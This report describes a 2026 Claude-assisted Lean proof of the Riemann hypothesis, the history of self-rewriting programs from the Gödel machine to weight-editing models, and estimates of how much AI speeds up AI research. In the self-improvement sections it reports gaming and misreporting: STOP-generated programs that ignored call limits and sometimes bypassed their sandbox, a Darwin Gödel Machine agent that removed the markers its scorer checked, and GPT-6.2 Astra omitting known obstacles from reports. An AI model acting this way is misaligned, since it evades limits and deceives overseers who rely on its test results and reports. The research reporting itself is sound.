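On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and one of the August result's two authors, published a four-page note on his website. Mint (2026) reports that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and that he shared Lean code so that others could check it. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

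### What the certificate covers

Very little of the code has to be read by a person. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. It takes a few lines:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
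    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words: take any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, and set aside the trivial zeros and the number 1. Then the real part of s is 1/2. (The exclusion of 1 is a formality. The zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.)

Other people had written and vetted this statement in advance, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the problem easier by mistranslating it. The certificate's criteria also predated the proof. The joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), takes them from a 12 November post on the Xena Project blog. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology documented many of the tests.

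| Possible fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different statement | Two programs compared it with a file that contains only Mathlib's statement | Identical |
| The code assumes something unproved | A list of every axiom it uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The published proof file does not come from the code | A rebuild on a machine without a network connection | All 61.5 billion bytes the same |
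| Lean's own checker has a bug | Independent checkers, including nanoda and con-leche | Accepted in about 28 and 3 minutes |
| Lean's logic has a flaw | Two checkers that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem | Accepted |

Checking the list of axioms also rules out the shortcuts that noze describes, because "sorry" and trust in the compiler both appear there as extra axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several checkers are better than one because they are written in different programming languages, so the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. The guarantee against flaws in Lean's logic assumes that set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics does.

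The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, but Sutherland's checks covered five theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof does not extend to all the wider classes of L-function for which mathematicians expect the same to hold.

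### What Alpöge and Claude each did

A certificate does not show who had the ideas, so the account of the work comes mainly from Alpöge. He and Claude started in earnest on 6 October, using an internal version of the model. They first tried to adapt existing methods, then turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October. The decisive combination came on 15 November and the generalised hypothesis a day later. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

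Alpöge particularly credits Claude with an idea about the length of a chain of theta lifts used in the proof. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Specialists are familiar with chains of fixed length, and letting the length grow with the problem seems to have been the important step. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted that he had not mastered some of the theory behind the proof.

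On DeepMind's scale, this would be a collaboration of the highest significance. It is hard to say how much the collaboration depended on Alpöge. He had years of training in number theory and had just proved a major result about the same zeros, so he was unusually well placed to judge which of Claude's suggestions deserved more time. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". To find out how much Alpöge mattered, someone would have to give the same model to less experienced mathematicians, or let it work alone.

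Anthropic also had an interest in the story because its shares had begun trading that week, and Alpöge himself called the timing horrible. This is a reason to be cautious about his description of Claude's role, but it does not affect the proof's validity, because the people who checked it did not have to rely on his word.

### Certified but not understood

Before the checks were complete, James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, put the chance that the proof was right at 98 or 99 per cent. Afterwards he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced a proof nobody fully understood. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects comments, some of them angrier, from several newspapers and journals. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release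 a proof without understanding it fully, and Andrew Granville of Montreal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first.

Conrad had a particular reason to care about how people work on the problem, because his former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo released a draft of a proof on the same day, after nearly twelve years of work without AI. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* says the draft is 940 pages long and has two authors. Conrad considered it credible, but it was incomplete, so it cannot yet replace the Lean proof.

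Alpöge could have waited until he understood the argument, but that might have taken months or years, and the hypothesis was immediately useful to other mathematicians. Many had published results that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. James McKee of Royal Holloway, quoted in RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?*, pointed out that these conditional results now become theorems. Mathematicians can use the conclusion of a proof in this way without understanding the proof. One had already used OpenAI's formalised zero-free region in Lean proofs about a different topic in number theory.

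Mathematicians often value a proof more for techniques they can use elsewhere than for its conclusion, but they must recognise a technique before they can reuse it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof does not explain why the hypothesis is true. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, cites a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly.

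The size of the proof probably exaggerates the amount of new mathematics in it. It depends directly only on Mathlib, so any known theory that Mathlib lacks has to be in the 17 million lines as well. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) offers a comparison. Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and it ran to about 14 million lines, although Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s and the human proof is short enough for specialists to read. (Many reports say that a readable version of the Riemann proof would fill 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said the number was a joke.)

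Mathematicians soon began to extract the argument. Sernau simplified it, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had also repeated the computer checks, drafted a guide. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note that explains how the proof is organised. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) gives an outline:

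1. Build a weighted sum over primes that is closely related to ψ(x), using only primes with certain remainders.
2. Evaluate it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and multiply the value at j⁴ by 4j³. The gap from one fourth power to the next is roughly 4j³, so each sample stands in for the stretch of numbers that follows it.
3. Show that the average of these samples stays below a certain limit.
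4. Suppose that some zero lay off the line. Its wave would eventually push the average above the limit, so there can be no such zero.

The limit has to hold only from above, because a wave that goes down must also come up. In six pages, Holtz proves step 4, that the limit implies the hypothesis, using results that were in the literature before Alpöge's release. She does not prove step 3, that the limit holds, and the explanation for that is still mostly in the code. Step 3 uses the chain of theta lifts and methods adapted from the Weil conjectures, which include a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. Pierre Deligne completed the proof of those conjectures in the 1970s, and number theorists had long hoped to carry something similar over to the ordinary whole numbers.

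The Clay Institute has to decide whether this counts as a solution. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the prize requires publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. An award before the end of 2028 is therefore very unlikely. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic, but said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge was eligible. By December the institute had moved the hypothesis from "Unsolved" to "Active" problems on its website, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*.

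### Proving, posing, building and explaining

The evidence is now strong for proving. A year after a company mistook the results of a literature search for ten discoveries, AI made the decisive contribution to a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859, and a whole community checked it. This goes well beyond selecting answers that a pretrained model would already give occasionally, since no feasible number of random attempts would produce 17 million lines of valid proof. It also supports the claim that a system that learns from symbols can use automatic checking to go beyond its texts, although an expert chose the direction in this case.

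There is much less evidence that AI can pose good questions. Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Institute chose the most famous problems on this list, and people had already established that they mattered. Lenat's AM proposed its own conjectures in the 1970s but soon ran out of interesting ones. A modern system could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, as the Live Science article points out, but most would lead nowhere. Even if AI acquires this ability, it will be hard to measure, because mathematicians can check a proof in a day but may need decades to find out whether a question was worth asking.

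Building a theory means finding concepts that make many problems easier at once. The growing chain of theta lifts could be such a concept, or it could be a trick that works only for this problem. Maynard told *Nature* that the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it properly. So far, the sources describe it as a new combination of existing methods. Nobody can tell whether the chain is more widely useful until specialists have tried those methods on other problems.

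AI's record is most mixed in explaining proofs. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof but thought the result too poor to publish. Yet Holtz wrote her note with help from ChatGPT, so AI can assist an expert who knows what needs explaining. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could reduce the whole proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, perhaps fewer than 1,000 (quoted in HeadTopics, *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*).

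## Programs that rewrite themselves, 2003 to 2026

Lenat's Eurisko caused bugs whenever it changed its own control program. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, described a machine that would avoid this by changing its code only after proving that the change was useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

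### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that runs two programs side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver that earns rewards, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the code of both programs. It continues until it finds a new program and a proof that switching to it now will bring more reward, on average, than leaving the code unchanged. The machine then switches to the new program, which may replace the proof searcher too.

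A Gödel machine can change its code only after proving that the change is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search. This prevents it from making a small improvement that would rule out a large one. The proof must also account for every later change the new program might make. One of Eurisko's heuristics had raised its own worth by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries, but a Gödel machine can redefine its reward only if the new definition is provably better as measured by the old one.

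Finding such a proof could take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tries all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones more time, so a program of n binary instructions gets about 1/2ⁿ of the total time. If a program of 100 binary instructions could write the necessary proof in one second, the search would need about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or 4 × 10²² years, to find that proof. The machine could replace its search with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow one. Schmidhuber left open which theorems to build in so that the machine would not have to start from nothing.

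Many useful changes also have no proof that anyone could find. A new testing tool might help one programming agent and confuse another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody can write axioms that predict this. Schmidhuber replied that people face the same limits on what they can prove. But programmers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but not proved. Schmidhuber had used testing himself in an earlier system, which undid changes that were not followed by faster rewards. He thought proof was more powerful, partly because a machine with only one life can't try out a long-term plan and start again. That limitation matters less for software in a laboratory, because researchers can run many copies and discard the failures.

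### Rewriting the code around a frozen model

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program, the improver, that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code, without changing GPT-4's weights, and did the same with the resulting improver in the next round. They tested each improver by scoring the programs it produced on a sample task.

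The main task was to learn a hidden rule about strings of ten bits. The rule selected some of the positions, and a string's label depended on whether the number of ones there was odd or even. A few of the labels were wrong, and the program had to predict the correct labels of new strings. Average scores on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five other tasks. It scored 75.1 per cent on a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the original scored 21.2, but only 22.1 on an assignment problem, where the original scored 20.6. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, self-improvement lowered the average scores.

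The tests were easy to game, even by accident. One program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent. This can happen if the code compares every prediction with every answer. With 50 of each, it makes 2,500 comparisons but still divides the number of matches by 50. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce limits on calls to the model, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so they were more likely to be kept. In another experiment, 0.42 per cent of 10,000 proposed improvements appeared to bypass the sandbox, a restricted environment for running generated code, and adding a written warning did not lower that share.

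Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a programming agent rewrite its own harness. The language model stayed frozen (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment), as did the rules of the search, and a programming benchmark judged the results. Each round had four steps:

1. The system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent read the records of its own benchmark attempts and proposed a new feature.
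3. It added the feature to its code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted ten tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Promising agents went on to more tasks.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent in a separate run. The new features let the agent view particular lines of a file, replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it, and have a model choose the best of several attempts.

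Zhang and colleagues found that these features also helped with another model and on another benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which had not been used to select the agent, it solved 28.9 per cent, about twice the original's score. However, the researchers had deliberately started with a very simple harness, and the final one was only about as good as the best open-source harness built by people. Much of the improvement probably came from rediscovering what human engineers already knew.

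In a side experiment meant to reduce false claims about using tools, one Darwin Gödel Machine agent also gamed its test, getting a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program checked for.

### Better algorithms for the next model

AlphaEvolve rewrites solutions to problems that people give it, not its own code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the models build on the better ones. The Gemini models stay frozen throughout. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator. Writing a good one can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

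AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices. The ordinary method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method first to the blocks and then within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows when a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. With ten levels, enough for matrices with about a million rows, it would take (48/49)¹⁰, or about 81 per cent, of the multiplications that Strassen's method takes. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Matej Balog, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, said he was surprised that it beat AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system built specifically for this kind of problem.

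Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution for about three quarters of them and found a better one for a fifth.

The result closest to self-improvement came when AlphaEvolve sped up a routine that Gemini uses to multiply large matrices. It found a better way to divide the work, which made the routine 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures are consistent if the routine had taken about 5 per cent of the training time, because running 1.23 times as fast saves 19 per cent of the routine's running time. Google DeepMind points out that this shortens training for the models that power AlphaEvolve itself.

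### Changing the model itself

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which changes a model's parameters, also called weights, by training the model on text it wrote itself. Given a passage, the model wrote out some of its implications, whereas in Absolute Zero a model writes its own exercises. If the passage said that a bridge opened in 1890, two years after building began, the model might write that building began in 1888. Ordinary fine-tuning on these sentences produced an updated model, which then answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

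Reinforcement learning used the updated model's accuracy as the reward, making the original model more likely to write the kinds of text that had worked. After this training, accuracy was 47 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent for fine-tuning on the passages themselves. The model's own text worked slightly better than text written by the much stronger GPT-4.1. But the way the model learned from the text stayed fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that in principle a model could write any procedure for changing itself, whereas SEAL's model chooses only training data and a few settings.

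Zweiger and colleagues also had a small Llama model choose how to train on coloured-grid puzzles from an early ARC benchmark. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent), compared with 8 of 40 (20 per cent) before reinforcement learning. But they tested it on only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

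In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November preprint, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights without any training. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and let it change most of its weights with Python code. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to compare edits or examine its internal numbers. The software blocked gradients, the calculations that ordinary training uses to adjust weights. The original model made all the decisions, and the edits affected only the copy it was testing.

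In the main experiment, the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 new problems with eight attempts each. The other two raised it by 4 and 0.5 percentage points, and the 0.5-point gain could easily be chance. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, adds that the model had submitted nothing in two earlier sessions, and reports finding no independent replication by 26 November.

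The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer that keeps a running summary of the text. The setting affects how quickly earlier text fades from that summary. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, once writing the same sentence 549 times, and the edit made this less common. In a session with a shorter token limit, 80.5 per cent of the original model's practice answers were cut off, but 96 per cent of the finished ones were right. The gain may therefore come mostly from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

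The Rio Times reports that in an experiment at MIT, GPT-6 Astra edited a small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by stopping it from repeating itself. GPT-6 Astra could not improve a second small model, which rarely repeated itself.

The repair experiment is better evidence that Qwen3.5 could diagnose a fault. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced a copy's accuracy from 58.5 per cent to zero, and told the model only that some values were corrupted. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in that matrix, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 healthy matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33 per cent. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55 per cent, so the model had correctly identified the fault but lost accuracy by altering healthy matrices too. Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 could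 not do this. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, while the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions mostly added random noise to their own weights and could no longer solve problems.

The preprint opens with Turing's remark, in a 1947 lecture, that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning. According to The Rio Times, his sentence continues, "but this of course does not get us very far."

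### Whether the gains compound

How much a machine improves by changing itself depends on how each round builds on the one before. In this invented example, every attempt in the top row gains a random amount between 0 and 4 points, while the first round in each of the other rows gains 2.

| How the rounds connect | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every round restarts from the original, and only the best result counts | 3.6 on average | 4.0 on average |
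| Each round builds on the last and gains 10 per cent less | 13 | 20 |
| Each round builds on the last and gains the same | 20 | 200 |
| Each round builds on the last and gains 10 per cent more | 32 | More than 275,000 |

The gains can grow as in the bottom row only if round two starts from the program round one produced. That program must also be better at making improvements, not just score higher, and this ability must grow fast enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find.

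| System | Does round two begin from round one's product? | Does it improve the improver? |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Yes, in theory | Yes, in theory |
| STOP | Yes | Its code, but not GPT-4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, or from an older agent in the archive | Its harness, but not the model or the search rules |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, within one problem | Slightly, through the training of later Gemini models |
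| SEAL | Yes for the skill of writing training text, but not for the facts learned | Its writing, but not its training method |
| Qwen3.5's weight edits | No | Not tested |

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the best evidence that an improver can itself improve. In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. In another run, each agent could build only on the latest version, and one bad change made later progress harder. Both the better improvers and the archive of earlier versions therefore seem to matter. Still, beating a fixed improver does not show that each round gains more than the last, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a longer run would keep improving.

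They also assume that an agent that solves more programming tasks will be better at rewriting itself. This is plausible because rewriting itself is a programming task, but it is not guaranteed. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at its sample task without getting better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be a good starting point.

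AlphaEvolve's loop includes training the model, but its contribution to that training is small. Ten successive savings of 1 per cent would reduce the resources needed for training by less than 10 per cent in total. If Google instead used a single saving for more training, the Chinchilla formula suggests that the loss of a model like Chinchilla would fall by only about 0.0004 nats, which is very unlikely to help AlphaEvolve find a larger saving next time. Savings from many such discoveries could add up, but engineers still have to choose which routines to improve.

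SEAL's model improves at writing its own training text, and each round of reinforcement learning continues from the last. But SEAL discards the facts the model learned from each passage before moving on to the next. When Zweiger and colleagues kept the updates and applied them one after another, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. SEAL also needs questions with known answers to calculate the reward, so its reinforcement learning can't use material that nobody has written questions about.

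Over the eight sessions run by Fan and colleagues, the accuracy of the model in use rose with each submitted edit. But every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the edit that gained 6.6 points did not build on the one that gained 4. Fan and colleagues write that the model "only gets better", but three unrelated results have a one in six chance of arriving in ascending order, so the rise is weak evidence of cumulative progress. A simple follow-up would be to let the edited model run the next session on its own weights and see whether it finds a better edit than the original model does.

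Researchers could run a similar comparison on the other systems by giving an early improver and a late one the same program and the same budget, then measuring how much each improves the program. If the late improver's advantage kept growing from round to round, that would be direct evidence of compounding.

A system that changes only its harness would eventually run into the limits of its frozen model. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the agent rewrite the program that trains the model, but they did not try this because training a large model takes so much computing power. The companies that can afford to train large models already use AI in that work.

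## How far AI speeds up AI research, 2026

AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent by improving a single routine. AI companies now also use models to write code, monitor training runs and find out why experiments failed, so the combined effect could be much larger. This combined effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI, so companies mostly count things that are easier to observe.

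### Code and tasks

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software in May, and that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, giving his own opinion, calculated from the eightfold increase that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model he tried. One common model raises the gain in each part of the work to the power of that part's share. If coding used to be half of the work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

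Readers of Kwa's post were less sure. By Amdahl's law, if coding used to take half of research time, even instant coding would only double the amount of code that research can use, so most of an eightfold increase would be wasted. One reader suggested that teams might test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic's second measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured tasks ran fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in their judgement would affect the result.

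OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, measures how often agents succeed at tasks the company's researchers give them. Agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. The results varied widely with the kind of work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two figures beyond the three in OpenAI's summary.

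| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

These are success rates on delegated tasks, so they don't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. They also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code to run finished models, the overall rate would be 52 per cent. If monitoring made up four fifths, the rate would be 68 per cent, even though the agents were no better at either task. OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the improvement.

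Whether an agent has succeeded is also partly a matter of judgement. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI's agents did much worse than METR's time horizons of 16 hours or more would suggest, probably in part because real research tasks are less clearly specified than test tasks.

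Infobae reports that in October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the heaviest tenth each used at least about $23,000 worth. These figures show how much work researchers try to hand over to agents, but they also include time agents spend on useless experiments.

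### Who supplies the ideas

In November OpenAI asked its researchers to say who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. This was a small start on the reporting that Sarma and colleagues had found missing.

For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, though models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

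This is some evidence of a shift, but it comes from a few people's memories of conversations. The second researcher's account shows how hard it is to assign credit, since the idea needed both contributions. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people have to check closely before running it on a large scale. One researcher was confident of having better judgement than agents about which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last long.

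OpenAI's records of what agents do point the same way. In September it sorted their output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category had grown since January, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the total. People may be keeping this work for themselves because agents do it badly, or because they enjoy it. (Planning also takes fewer words than programming, so a count of tokens understates its importance.)

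In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

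The study covers only two projects, and the original authors may have been stricter with approaches that differed from their own. Both companies have also released stronger models since. The study is still valuable because it separates engineering from research more clearly than the companies' own figures do. An agent can run every experiment successfully and still fail to produce a paper worth publishing, which a count of completed tasks would not show.

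### What OpenAI's High rating means

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce new ways. A model meets the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. To meet the Critical threshold, it must either be a superhuman research scientist or make it possible to develop a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

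One result in OpenAI's November report is directly relevant to the High threshold. Its researchers compared working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, and 27 of 28 preferred the newest model. They were well placed to judge, but their preference doesn't measure output. Researchers may also care less about an agent's skill than about being able to use it at any hour and run 16 copies of it.

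The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests it used:

- finding the cause of a failed experiment from its code and logs
- writing a short program that makes a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model to a given accuracy
- improving a trained model at a particular task within a fixed budget
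- building models for machine-learning competitions

Mowshowitz was struck by a huge improvement on the third test. A program can score the results of all five tests, and in each one somebody else has decided what the model should work on. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can do an engineer's work, but much weaker evidence that it can choose research directions.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company can release a model at the High level. A model could alter test results or mislead researchers about an experiment. This could look like ordinary work and affect the next model without anybody noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, which is a problem because OpenAI relies partly on AI to judge whether agents have succeeded.

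### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

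In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so the public statement gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

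METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence and doubts, METR put the speed-up at about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

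The estimate depends on three unreleased Anthropic models, stronger than any public one, whose scores METR included. When Anthropic released its small model Haiku 5.5, it had given a figure of 1.7, which excluded the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that with only the public models, one can still argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change in the trend.

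METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. So if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

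The timing suggests that something else helped start the acceleration. The index began to rise faster around October 2025, yet Claude still led less than 1 per cent of the research in February 2026. AI can speed up work without leading it, and programmers were already using Claude heavily by then. But the measured growth in Claude's more independent work came too late to explain the first few months of the acceleration.

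Another explanation, from Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic was catching up. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, but in November their best models scored nearly the same. A company behind the leader can progress faster because it knows what is possible, so its trend may overstate how fast the whole field is moving. However, Epoch's index covers only released models, while METR's estimate included stronger ones that Anthropic had not released.

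Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several doubts that METR raised about its own figure. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general progress. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have helped competitors go faster too.

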